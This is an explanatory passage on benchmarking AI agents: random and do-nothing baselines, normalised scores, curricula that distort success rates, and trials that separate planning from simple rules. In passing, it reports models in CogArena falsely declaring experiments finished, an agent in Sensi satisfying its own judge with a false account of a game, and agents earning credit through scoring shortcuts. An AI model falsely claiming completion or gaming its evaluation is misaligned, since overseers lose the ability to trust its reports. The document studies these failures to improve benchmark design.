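If a share p of random networks solves a task, the chance that at least one of N networks solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for repeated attempts at the five rooms. On CartPole, where p = 3%, someone who tries 100 random networks has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Finding one takes about 33 tries on average. Oller and colleagues therefore call the task trivial. The best random network also passed the usual success threshold on a continuous version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, but no random network passed the threshold on the other three tasks.

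The formula also applies when reporting the best of several training runs, or when counting a task as solved if any of an agent's attempts passes. An agent with a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A baseline that chooses uniformly at random among all possible actions is informative only when there are reasonably few of them. If an agent types free text, random characters will almost never complete a task such as booking a flight, so the baseline's success rate is close to zero however easy the task is.

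### Testing a score against chance

A significance test gives the probability that a random agent would do at least as well as the agent being tested. If that probability, the p-value, is below a cut-off, usually 0.05, researchers reject the hypothesis that the agent acts at random. The table shows the test results for 100 independent episodes of each version of the five-room task.

| A wrong door | Chance level | Agent's successes | p-value |
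|---|---|---|---|
| ends the episode | 0.4% | 3 of 100 | 0.008 |
| sends the agent back to the start (200 attempts) | 56% | 60 of 100 | 0.25 |
| leaves the agent in the same room (30 doors) | 99% | 100 of 100 | 0.29 |

A 3% success rate is strong evidence against chance in the first row, but even a 100% success rate is weak evidence in the last. On the forgiving version, the agent would need 244 consecutive successes to get a p-value below 0.05. It would be better to lower the limit on doors so that the random agent fails more often.

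Some tests have too few trials for any result to be statistically significant. An agent that guesses on four two-way choices will get all four right with probability 1/16, or about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. In *CogArena*, a benchmark in which AI models complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dropped a planned measure because it relied on only four trials per session.

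They also had to deal with trials that were not independent. A model that settles into giving the same response produces long runs of right or wrong answers, and a hundred such trials contain less information than a hundred separate ones. For one common type of test, the researchers replaced the number of trials n with an effective number:

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between each trial's result and the next. In the most repetitive tenth of cases it was about 0.75 or higher, so 100 trials counted as at most 14 independent ones. Guessing gets at least 65 of 100 two-way choices right with probability 0.002, but at least 9 of 14, nearly the same proportion, with probability 0.21. A second method, which resampled blocks of consecutive trials, suggested that the formula is somewhat too strict.

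Rejecting chance shows only that the agent's behaviour isn't random, which is a very low bar. In the earlier example where a wrong door only uses up a turn, a random agent succeeds 60% of the time if the limit is cut to 15 doors. An agent that picks doors at random but never retries one that has just failed needs at most three doors per room, so it always succeeds. After 100 episodes its p-value is below 10⁻²², even though it only remembers its last couple of mistakes and never considers where a door leads.

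Trained agents' results can be ambiguous in the same way. In a foraging task that Voudouris and colleagues ran for 100 episodes, all the other agents did significantly better than the random one. They included Dreamer-v3, a model-based learner, and an agent with a hand-written rule to head for whatever food its sensors detected. The difference between these two was not statistically significant.

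### CogArena's chance floor

CogArena (October 2026) shows how much credit a scoring system can give to random behaviour. Each session gets a composite score from 0 to 100. Completing the experiment counts for 15%, and accuracy compared with the people in the original studies counts for 35%. The other 50% depends on whether the data show patterns that people reliably produce, such as staying longer at one food patch when the next is far away. Two of the ten experiments have no accuracy score, so the other two components share its weight.

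Fernandez and colleagues wrote an agent that presses a random valid key on every trial, and ran it ten times on each experiment. It completed all 100 sessions, which none of the four main models did, and its mean composite score was 31.31. About 16.6 of those points came from finishing the sessions.

The rest of the floor comes from the part of the score about human patterns. There, a statistically significant effect in the expected direction earns full credit, and a non-significant one earns half. The random agent averaged 0.184 out of 1 on this part. It passed only 15 of the 384 tests its sessions allowed, about 4%, so most of its credit must have come from non-significant effects that happened to point the right way.

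The four models, all from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges, averaged 58.6, 44.2, 36.1 and 26.4 over all sessions. The lowest, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, scored below the random agent mainly because it finished few of the experiments it started. It averaged 48.3 over the sessions with enough data to judge its behaviour. Of the 233 sessions in which any of the models failed a completion check, 191 ended because the model declared the experiment finished when it wasn't. The random agent can't make that mistake, because its script presses keys until the experiment ends. The script also had the advantage of starting with the valid keys, whereas the models had to work out how to use the page.

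In the foraging experiment, by contrast, all four models scored below the random agent, even in sessions with enough data, averaging 24.9 to 30.2 against its 32.6. The agent repeatedly decides whether to keep harvesting a patch that yields less and less or to travel to a fresh one. The models stayed on 96% of decisions. The random agent left about half the time, which was closer to the best policy and earned more reward. A more expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its only session, so the result doesn't hold for models in general.

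The random agent also helped find bad measures. An early measure for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect) was whether the agent ever cooperated. Over 15 rounds, a random agent cooperates at least once with probability 99.997%. Fernandez and colleagues replaced this measure with a stricter one, which requires the agent to cooperate significantly more than half the time after the opponent has cooperated. The random agent did not pass the new measure in any of the nine sessions where it could be tested.

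They made three more changes to an experiment about combining elements to discover new ones. Two measures, the rate of discoveries and the share of combinations that the agent hadn't already tried, now have to exceed a ceiling based on random play. They deleted a third, meant to detect a preference for elements that lead to many others, because random play produced the same pattern simply by using the basic elements more often. After the changes, the random agent passed no measure in half or more of its sessions. The random baseline for this experiment is still only approximate, since the random agent made 80 attempts and the models could make up to 200.

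### Normalised scores

When tasks use different units, researchers often rescale each score so that random play is 0 and some reference is 1:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

The reference is often a human player. Atari research has used this formula since a 2015 study by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, and *ANO* (2026) still uses that study's random and human scores. *ANO* also applies the formula to simulated robots, with a trained agent as the reference. The scores in the table are from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which reprints them for 26 games.

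| Game | Random | Human | Random as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 1,598.0 | 2,665.5 | 60% |
| Crazy Climber | 10,780.5 | 35,829.4 | 30% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 6% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 0.04% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | not meaningful |

If we divided an agent's score by the human score without subtracting the random score from both, a random agent would get 60% at Krull and 30% at Crazy Climber. The ratio would also make no sense at Pong, where scores can be negative. With the subtraction, an agent that ties at Pong and scores 0 gets 20.7/35.3, or 59%.

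Dividing by the random score works even less well. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari software from the previous section, tried this and found that scores of 10 to 20 in Freeway turned into thousands, because the random agent scores almost nothing there. The chicken has to keep going up to cross the road, and random moves keep taking it back down. The paper also tried a broader set of 37 baselines, including agents that choose the same action throughout, and used their lowest and highest scores as the ends of the scale.

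The formula can produce extreme scores when the random score is close to the reference, because the denominator is then small. In Krull, the human scores only 1,067.5 points more than random play, so an agent with 8,003 points gets 600%. If the same agent does no better than chance in five other games, its mean over the six games is 100%, which looks like human-level play, but its median is 0%. *ANO* reports the mean, the median, and a mean that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

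A small denominator also magnifies noise. On the five-room task with 30 doors, chance is 98.8%. If the reference is 100%, an agent that succeeds in 99 of 100 episodes gets a normalised score of 18%, and one that succeeds in 98 gets −64%, a difference of 82 percentage points from a single episode.

If the reference does worse than random play, better agents get lower normalised scores. *Differentiable Tree Search Network* (2024) had this problem in two of the 16 Procgen games, Heist and Maze, where the baseline policy scored below the random agent. For example, if random play scores 4 and the reference scores 3, an agent that scores 5 gets a normalised score of (5 − 4)/(3 − 4), or −100%, while an agent that scores 2 gets +200%.

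Random actions can also do damage, so a scale that sets the random agent's score to zero can be misleading. Suppose an agent manages a company's files. A competent employee would add 100 points of value, leaving the files alone would add none, and a random agent would delete files and score −1,000. An agent that scores −500 would get a normalised score of 500/1,100, or 45%, although the company would be better off without it.

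Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the random baseline because a normalised score of zero can mean "harmless" in one environment and "disastrous" in another. In Minecraft, a block-building game, random actions would almost certainly change very little, so the random score is only slightly below the score with no agent. In other environments, random actions could wreck everything. Marklund et al. instead set the threshold between beneficial and harmful performance at the value of what happens when nobody deploys an agent. On that scale, the agent that manages the files gets −500%.

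### Agents that do nothing

A do-nothing agent is even easier to write than a random one, and it can reveal flaws that a random agent misses. The clearest example is the agent from the first section, which passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by returning only empty responses. An agent based on GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model at the time, passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues found that the do-nothing agent would also pass 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks. These results are from 2025 and apply to τ-bench as it was then.

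The flaw was in the scoring, which compared the final state of the database after each episode with the correct one. When a customer makes a legitimate request, such as changing a flight that allows changes, the correct final state contains the new booking. When a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, so the correct final state is the same as the initial one. An agent that did nothing therefore got the same score as one that looked up the booking, read the fare rules and refused. Requests that the agent should refuse made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the same shares that the do-nothing agent passed.

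A random agent would be a poor way to detect tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. If it changed bookings at random, it would fail those tasks, and its low score would make the benchmark look sound.

Subtracting the 38% baseline from an agent's score doesn't correct it, because the agent may have failed some of the impossible tasks by making a change it should have refused. GPT-4o could have scored 35% by passing none of the possible tasks and refusing nearly all the impossible ones, or by passing 56% of the possible tasks (35 out of 62) and mishandling every impossible one. Separate success rates for the two groups would distinguish these cases. The benchmark would also need evidence that a refusal was competent, for example that the agent looked up the ticket and gave the customer the right reason.

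The same weakness can occur without a database. Some questions in WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, have no answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading the replies accepted an empty one as correct. In their checklist for benchmark designers, they recommend final states complex enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to match them.

A do-nothing agent passes these tasks through a scoring shortcut, which is any way to earn credit without the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measure the effect of a shortcut as a difference between two scores:

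G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

If τ-bench had required evidence of a competent refusal, the do-nothing agent would have scored zero on the airline tasks, so the gap between its two scores there is 0.38. For other agents, finding the score without the shortcut usually takes more work. Researchers can close the shortcut and rerun the agent, or compare with runs that never had access to it. Shao and colleagues found gaps from 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the five cases where they had suitable comparisons. They chose cases with a known shortcut, so these gaps show how large the effect can be but don't estimate how common it is.

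A faulty scoring rule can give credit for an empty or invalid answer, so an agent can benefit from a shortcut without looking for one. Random and do-nothing agents are good at exposing such faults. They won't find shortcuts that take skill to use, such as locating a published solution, so a benchmark on which both score zero may still have a large loophole for a capable agent.

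## Success rates under a training curriculum

Comparing an agent with a baseline only makes sense if both attempt the same tasks. The tasks often change during training because many researchers use a curriculum. A curriculum is a schedule that orders or selects tasks, usually from easy to hard and often based on the agent's own success. It is useful because an agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. But it also determines which tasks count toward the success rate, so a weak agent on easy tasks can have the same success rate as a strong agent on hard ones.

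### How a curriculum chooses tasks

The simplest curricula have fixed stages. The designer puts the tasks in order, and the agent spends a set number of steps on each stage, however well it does.

Some curricula move the agent to harder tasks when its success rate passes a threshold. In an experiment in *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a small language model started with three-letter words, and the words grew by one letter whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster and ended with a higher reward than a model that practised on all word lengths from the start.

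An agent can also pass a threshold by luck. Suppose its true success rate on a stage is 40%, and it moves up as soon as it passes at least 7 episodes in a batch of 10. It has a 5.5% chance of moving up after any one batch, but about a 68% chance of doing so within 20 batches. The stage an agent has reached is therefore weak evidence of its ability, unless the rule uses many episodes or moves failing agents back down.

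A curriculum can also adjust the difficulty continuously. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, do this for language models that practise on puzzles derived from programming problems. After each training step, a controller updates the difficulty d of each type of puzzle:

new d = d + β × (success rate − τ)

Here τ is the target success rate, β sets the size of the adjustment, and the difficulty d stays between zero and a maximum. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2, a 75% success rate raises the difficulty by half a level, and a 25% success rate lowers it by the same amount.

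Finally, a curriculum can generate many levels and favour those of middling difficulty. In *GenEnv* (2025), a task generator earns the most reward when the agent succeeds at half of its tasks. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, rank levels by a score called learnability:

learnability = p(1 − p)

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on the level. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. One justification for this formula is that p is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much it could still improve, so their product is a rough expected improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on that level.

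With its default settings, their method runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels then come from this set, and the other half are random. After 50 rounds of training, the method discards the set and builds a new one with the updated agent.

Aiming for a 50% success rate also has a more practical advantage when training language models. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. With eight attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 and 15% at p = 0.98. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic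 Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give this reason for targeting about 50% when training a small model to build and repair web pages.

A middling success rate doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) points out that learnability is only a proxy for future improvement. If an exit is behind one of two identical doors and nothing indicates which, every agent succeeds half the time. The level always has the highest possible learnability, even though practice can't improve the success rate.

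### When the curriculum sets the success rate

A controller with a target of 50% changes the difficulty until the agent succeeds about half the time. From then on, the success rate during training mostly reflects the controller's setting.

To see this in numbers, suppose an agent of ability c succeeds at difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − c)). The controller settles where this probability equals τ, which happens at

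d = c − ln(τ / (1 − τ))

For τ = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the difficulty settles at c.

| | Ability | Success during training | Difficulty reached | Success at difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 3 | 50% | 3 | 12% |
| Strong agent | 9 | 50% | 9 | 98% |

The two agents have identical success rates during training, so only the difficulty reached or a test at a fixed difficulty shows which is better. If we raised the target success rate to 70%, both agents would succeed 70% of the time without being any more capable, because the difficulty would settle 0.85 levels lower for each.

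The success rate becomes informative again at the ends of the difficulty scale, where the controller can't adjust any further. But Xu and colleagues temporarily drop a puzzle type after five steps at the maximum difficulty or five steps without a success. This makes sense for training because there is little to learn in either case, though it also removes the clearest successes and failures from the running average.

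Difficulty also has problems as a measure. *RLVE* (2025) trained a language model on many types of problem with adaptive difficulty, and after 400 steps the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the type. Each type defines its own levels, so level 12 in one may be easier than level 3 in another. A higher level may also require no new ability. In *SCALER*, difficulty is often the length of a list or the number of connections in a network, and a rule that works for short lists may also work for long ones. The four hand-written rules for the Delivery task, which involve no planning beyond the next action, would reach the highest level of any curriculum that only added packages.

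Some curricula have no target success rate. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) picks levels with high estimated regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. PLR has to approximate regret because the best possible reward is usually unknown. Rutherford and colleagues tested two approximations on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task and found that neither reliably identified levels the agent could solve only sometimes. One approximation was slightly higher on levels with higher success rates, so the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered, which inflates the success rate during training.

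Obando-Ceron and colleagues found the opposite in the most complex of three sets of physics tasks, where PLR kept replaying levels with low success rates and low learnability. They also point out that the same curriculum rule can produce different training tasks for different learners. Two agents trained under the same rule may therefore have training success rates measured on different tasks.

### Averages over stages

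Averages can hide failure on the one task that matters. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on four easy stages and 10% of the time on the final one, its average is

(4 × 95% + 10%) / 5 = 78%

An agent that succeeds 78% of the time on every stage can have the same average success rate as an agent that does better on the earlier stages, but succeed nearly eight times as often on the final task.

The opposite misreading occurs when a new stage begins. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on the first stage, and the curriculum adds a second that it can't do yet. If the two alternate, the average falls to 47.5% although the agent has forgotten nothing. For this reason, *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects in three stages, plots success separately for each group of starting conditions. A drop in one group's curve would be evidence of a lost skill.

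### The operant chamber

Voudouris and colleagues compared training with and without a curriculum on a virtual operant chamber, modelled on the boxes in which psychologists train animals to press a lever for food. The agent has to press a button, which makes food appear nearby, and then fetch the food. Walls surround the button on three sides, so the agent must approach it from the front. The curriculum moves the starting position further away in five stages:

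1. Directly in front of the button, where the agent is likely to hit it by accident.
2. Further back.
3. In the middle of the arena.
4. At a random point on a line across the middle.
5. Anywhere in the arena, which is the final task.

Each stage lasts 400,000 steps, for a total of two million. The stages are cumulative, so the agent alternates between the newest starting condition and all the earlier ones. This leaves little time for the final task, which makes up a fifth of the episodes in the last stage and doesn't appear before then. If all episodes took equally long, the final task would get 80,000 steps, or 4% of the total, and the first starting position would get about 913,000, or 46%. With the success rates from the averaging example, the average success rate over all of training would be about 92%, even though the agent fails at the final task nine times out of ten.

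The researchers trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on this curriculum, and trained another copy of each for two million steps on the final task alone. They then ran these four agents, a random agent and a hand-written rule for 100 test episodes each on the final task. Six agents make 15 pairs, and comparing that many makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance, so they multiplied each p-value by 15, up to a maximum of 1.

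| Scores on the final task | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|
| PPO with curriculum against random agent | 1.0 |
| PPO with curriculum against PPO without | 1.0 |
| Hand-written rule against random agent | 0.36 |
| Dreamer-v3 without curriculum against random agent | below 0.000001 |
| Dreamer-v3 with curriculum against Dreamer-v3 without | 0.036 |

PPO without the curriculum never learned to press the button. With the curriculum, it learned to solve some configurations, which the paper describes as demonstrating how curricula help these agents learn. But its test scores did not differ significantly from the random agent's and ranked slightly lower on average.

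Early success in this curriculum is also weak evidence of learning, because a random agent will sometimes bump into a button right in front of it. Success by chance is therefore more likely in the first stage than in the last. A fair baseline for an average over several stages is a random agent's success rate on the same mixture of stages.

The paper is inconsistent about the hand-written rule. It first says that the rule did better than chance, then lists it among the agents that did not differ significantly from the random one. The p-value would be 0.024 without adjusting for the other 14 comparisons, so whether the difference is significant depends on that adjustment.

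Dreamer-v3 improved with the curriculum. However, the comparison involves only one trained agent per condition, and the 100 episodes only show how these two agents vary between attempts. A second training run might have given a larger difference or none. The improvement also does not show that Dreamer-v3 plans in this task, although it is a model-based learner. An agent could succeed by heading for the food when it is in view and for the front of the button when it is not.

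### Fourteen curricula on five robots

A curriculum might help because it responds to the agent's progress, or only because it includes easy levels. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, separated these explanations in a benchmark of simulated four-legged robots that walk over rough ground. They ran 14 curricula on five robots, five times each, for 350 training runs. Eight numbers describe each level, including the slope, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps. A difficulty setting scales these features from 0 (flat ground) to 1 (full difficulty). The robot succeeds if it never falls and ends the episode at least a set distance from where it started.

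The terrain curriculum follows common practice in robotics. Each terrain comes in 11 versions, from flat to full difficulty, and 32 copies of the robot try the current version. If at least half of them succeed, the next version is harder. Otherwise, if they walked less than half the assigned distance on average, the next version is easier.

The two controls for an easy start don't adjust difficulty to the robot's progress. One sets every training level to a difficulty of 0.1, and the other gives each level a random difficulty. The table shows success rates for Go1, a commercial robot from Unitree.

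| Training levels | Random levels | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Full difficulty throughout | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Easy throughout | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Random difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |

The random levels are new but come from the same generator as the training levels, with difficulty set to 0.25. The held-out terrain consists of seven structured types that none of the methods trained on, including regular staircases, trenches and waves.

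On the random levels, the terrain curriculum beats training at full difficulty by 27.4 percentage points, but easy levels alone account for 26.7 of those points. If Gilewicz and colleagues had compared the curriculum only with training at full difficulty, adjusting difficulty to the robot's progress would have seemed far more important than it is. On held-out terrain, the curriculum gains 15.6 points, compared with 8.4 for easy levels and 12.3 for random difficulty. Promotion and demotion may explain the curriculum's 3.3-point advantage over random difficulty, which is small but statistically significant.

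The tie on random levels may partly reflect a ceiling. The robots receive commands to walk and turn, and a robot that turns may end up close to where it started, so even a Go1 that followed its commands perfectly would cover the required distance on only about 70% of levels. Three of the methods in the table are close to that maximum. At difficulty 0.5, easy training reaches 46.8% and the terrain curriculum 50.6%, a significant difference.

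Discrepancies between the two tests are larger on other robots. One curriculum edits easy levels and favours those on which the robot is improving. On Google's Barkour, it nearly ties with the terrain curriculum on random levels (59.0% against 60.1%) but falls 12.7 points behind on held-out terrain. A sampler that uses learnability scores only 31.1% on Barkour's random levels but has the best result on held-out terrain, at 45.2%. On three of the five robots, the best method on random levels isn't the best on held-out terrain.

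Even good results on held-out terrain don't show that the robot plans its route. The network that controls the legs gets no input about the ground ahead, so the robot can't adjust its steps to an obstacle before touching it.

### Worst levels and impossible levels

An agent with a good average may still fail badly on some levels, so researchers sometimes report its success rate on the worst quarter of them. Gilewicz and colleagues used a simulation to show that this figure can be far too low. They simulated four episodes on each of 2,000 levels where the agent's true success rate was 0.5, and the quarter of levels with the lowest simulated scores averaged 0.19.

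The error comes from using the same episodes to rank the levels and to score them. With four episodes at even odds, an agent fails all four on about 1 level in 16 and succeeds exactly once on 1 in 4. Among 2,000 levels, that makes about 125 with no successes and 500 with one. The worst 500 levels therefore consist of the 125 with none and 375 of those with one:

375 successes / (500 levels × 4 episodes) = 0.1875

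All of these levels are equally hard, and the agent did worst on the bottom ones by chance. The remedy is to rank the levels on one set of episodes, score them on another, then swap the sets and average the two results. In the simulation, this gave a success rate of 0.49. Rutherford and colleagues also run the agent again on the selected levels. The same error can make an agent look better than it is, since the best quarter of these levels would appear to have a success rate of 0.81.

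Even a perfect agent can have a low success rate if some levels are impossible. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, trained agents on levels that paired an instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", with a grid of rooms. When they drew the instruction and grid independently, only 2.7% of the levels were solvable, because most instructions mentioned something that the grid didn't contain or the agent couldn't reach. When they limited the instructions to objects in the grid, 83.4% were solvable. These percentages are the success rates a perfect agent would have.

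The share of solvable pairs also changed how much the curriculum seemed to help. When only 2.7% of pairs were solvable, an agent trained on random pairs learned to solve almost nothing, while agents trained with PLR and a related method did far better. When 83.4% were solvable, random training did as well as the curricula, scoring about 91.6% on the test problems. The curricula's large advantage in the first case therefore came mainly from filtering out impossible pairs.

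This filtering can raise the success rate during training even if the agent learns nothing. The share of solvable pairs in the curricula's store of training problems rose to nearly 100%. An agent that could solve half of all solvable pairs and never improved would succeed on 1.35% of the independent pairs, but on 50% of an equally varied set in which every pair is solvable.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only on solvable levels, if they can identify them. Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable if any of their trained robots passes it at least once, and they use separate episodes to check solvability and to score the robots. A level that none of their robots pass may still be solvable, so the measure depends on which robots they trained.

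### Finishing the curriculum without learning the game

A curriculum can promote an agent reliably only if the test for promotion is reliable. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a language-model agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The first version had no curriculum and won two levels. The second worked through three topics in order: what each action does, how actions affect the player's energy, and how to win. After each turn, a language model scored the agent's understanding of the current topic from 1 to 10. Once the score reached 8, the agent moved to the next topic, carrying its conclusions forward as established facts.

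The second version finished its curriculum in about 32 actions and won no levels. The failure began with the model that described how the screen changed after each action. It sometimes reported a move to the left as a move to the right, or described the energy display as decoration. The agent used these descriptions to build a coherent but false account of the game. The scoring model checked the account for consistency but not accuracy, and gave it a high score.

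Arjmandi reports that the agent learned 50 to 94 times as efficiently as a system that reportedly needs 1,600 to 3,000 actions per game. But this comparison uses the 32 actions the agent took to satisfy its own judge, and a judge that always gave full marks would have cut that to about three. Arjmandi also concludes that the curriculum works and that only the agent's perception needs fixing. That may be right, but a curriculum that taught nothing could have produced the same rising scores. Supporting the claim would require a version that sees correctly and wins. The two versions also used different language models, so the comparison between them doesn't show that the curriculum caused the drop from two levels to none.

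Choubey and colleagues guard against this kind of failure. In their web-page tasks, language models provide part of the reward, while human experts or a separate judge provide a check that is not part of the reward. If the language models' reward rises on a type of task while the check stays flat, the researchers withdraw that type for human review. In *Sensi*, the game's own score could have served as such a check, since it stayed at zero levels while the marks for understanding rose.

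### What a curriculum result must state

A claim such as "78% success after curriculum training" cannot be interpreted without the success rate on the final task alone, measured in episodes that are not used to decide promotion or choose levels. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 128 separate episodes for each goal in each of five training runs, and the results never affect the curriculum. With 128 episodes, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points per run if the true success rate is 50%.

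Researchers must also report how they chose the test goals and what share of them is solvable. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* tested several candidate goals and kept those on which at least one method had some success. This excluded two goals, including obtaining a stone sword or better. The choice is understandable, since a goal that no method can reach doesn't help to compare methods, but the results describe only goals that at least one method sometimes reached.

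A report of success during training needs to include the rule for choosing tasks, any target success rate, the difficulty reached, and separate results for each stage. Tests on new tasks also need separate results for new examples of familiar types and for types left out of training. Choubey and colleagues report both. Their main quality score rose from 0.630 to 0.795 on familiar types of web-page task and from 0.598 to 0.700 on unfamiliar types, a gain about 60% as large.

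The number of training runs matters as much as the number of episodes. On W01-TEK, a robot built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, one curriculum averaged 70.3% success over five runs, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points. Because the runs varied so much, this was not significantly worse than the best method's 91.2%. Easy training averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and was significantly worse than the best method. Reporting only the significance tests would make the first curriculum look better than easy training.

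Researchers should compare the success rate under a curriculum with the rates from a random agent, from training on the final task alone, and from training on easy tasks regardless of the agent's progress, all with the same budget. That budget must include the computation used to choose tasks. In the robot benchmark, curricula that stored and replayed levels used a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score levels, without training the robot. Other methods trained a second robot alongside the first to help estimate regret. The official budget left out the second robot's steps, so these methods used twice as much simulation as the others.

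## Trials on which a simple rule and a planner act differently

An agent can score well above chance on held-out tasks either by planning or by following a simple rule that happens to work. To tell these apart, researchers use discriminating trials, on which a planner and a simple rule would lead to different actions. They list the simple rules that could explain the agent's success, work out which trials each rule would pass, and test the agent mainly on trials that a planner would pass and the rules would fail. Outcome devaluation, in which researchers make a reward worthless after training, uses the same logic.

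### Which trials rule out which rules

In the Delivery task with limited fuel, an agent could deliver both packages without planning by always fetching the farther one first. Ruling this out requires testing the agent on another layout, where a planner would fetch the nearer package first.

The table shows how many moves each agent needs in three corridors. Each position is the number of squares to the right of the target, so −3 is three squares to its left. The agent has fuel for 17 moves.

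| Layout | Agent at | Packages at | Nearest to agent first | Farthest from agent first | Farthest from target first | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 and 7 | 19 (fails) | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 8 | 4 and 7 | 16 | 22 (fails) | 16 | 16 |
| C | −4 | −3 and 5 | 14 | 20 (fails) | 20 (fails) | 14 |

An agent that passes both layouts A and C can't be following any of the three rules, but one that passes A and B could still be starting with the package farthest from the target. With fuel for 22 moves, every agent would pass every layout, so the test would not distinguish planners from agents that follow a rule.

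Passing all three layouts still wouldn't prove that the agent plans. After the first delivery, each remaining package requires one round trip from the target, so only the choice of the first package affects the total distance. The agent can always make that choice correctly with a formula. It takes each package's distance from the agent, subtracts the package's distance from the target, and starts with the package that has the smallest result. This gives the shortest route for any number of packages, so trials in an open corridor can't distinguish an agent using the formula from a planner. Trials on a map with walls could, if the agent measured distances as though the walls weren't there.

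### The arithmetic

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the agent plans, divided by its probability if the agent follows the rule. If a planner and a rule-follower would each pass 95% of ordinary trials, a pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1 and a failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.05 = 1. Multiplying these ratios across trials still gives 1, so even a million ordinary trials would favour neither explanation.

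Now suppose that a planner passes 90% of discriminating trials and the rule passes 20%. Each pass favours the planner by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. Five passes and one failure give

4.5⁵ × 1/8 ≈ 231

So the result is about 230 times as likely if the agent plans as if it follows the rule. The odds that the agent plans also depend on what we believed beforehand. If we had thought the rule ten times as likely as planning, the odds would now be about 23 to 1 in favour of planning.

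An overall average would obscure this evidence. If a benchmark mixes these six trials with 94 ordinary ones, the planner will pass 94.7 of the 100 on average and the rule 90.5. Each score varies by a couple of points through chance alone, so the two agents could easily score the same. Benchmark designers can avoid this by including many more trials on which the two act differently and reporting those results separately.

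The figure of 230 to 1 also assumes that the pass rates are realistic, that the trials are independent, and that the agent didn't train on them. If the rule actually passes 40% of the discriminating trials, the ratio drops to about 10 to 1. Six near-copies of one layout might be worth little more than a single trial, because an agent that has the right habit for one has it for all of them. An agent that trained on the trials could have stored the answers.

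Assuming that the list of rules is complete usually causes the most trouble. A rule nobody has thought of might pass 85% of the discriminating trials. Five passes in six would then be 1.13 times as probable under that rule as under planning, so the result would be strong evidence against the listed rule but no evidence against the unlisted one.

### Hand-written rules as baselines

A researcher can measure a simple rule's pass rate by writing the rule as a program and running it on the same trials as the agent, which gives a heuristic baseline. If the program does as well as a trained agent, the agent's score is no evidence that the agent does anything more sophisticated than the rule.

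Voudouris and colleagues ran a simple rule-based program in their foraging experiment, and its scores did not differ significantly from Dreamer-v3's (p = 0.18, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). A tree in the middle of the arena drops ten pieces of food, and the agent has to collect them all before its health runs out. The program casts 45 rays across the 60 degrees in front of it and heads for any food they detect. If it gets stuck, it moves forwards and to a randomly chosen side until it is free. Dreamer-v3 has 200 million parameters and had trained on the task for a million steps.

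The similar scores don't prove that the two agents are equally good. The agents also had different information, since the rays identify whatever they hit, while Dreamer-v3 had to learn to recognise food in a 64 by 64 pixel image. So Dreamer-v3 may well have learned something that the program didn't have to learn, but it could simply have learned to see food and walk towards it. A better test of planning would arrange the food so that heading for whatever is in view leads to a long route, and then compare the agents' routes.

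The rule also did well on the 900 tasks based on animal experiments. In the competition, Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th of 64, the rule 27th and the random agent 60th. The rule was also competitive on a group of tasks called Internal Modelling, in which the lights go out for part of the episode. Despite the group's name, a program can evidently pass a fair number of these tasks without a model of what it can't see.

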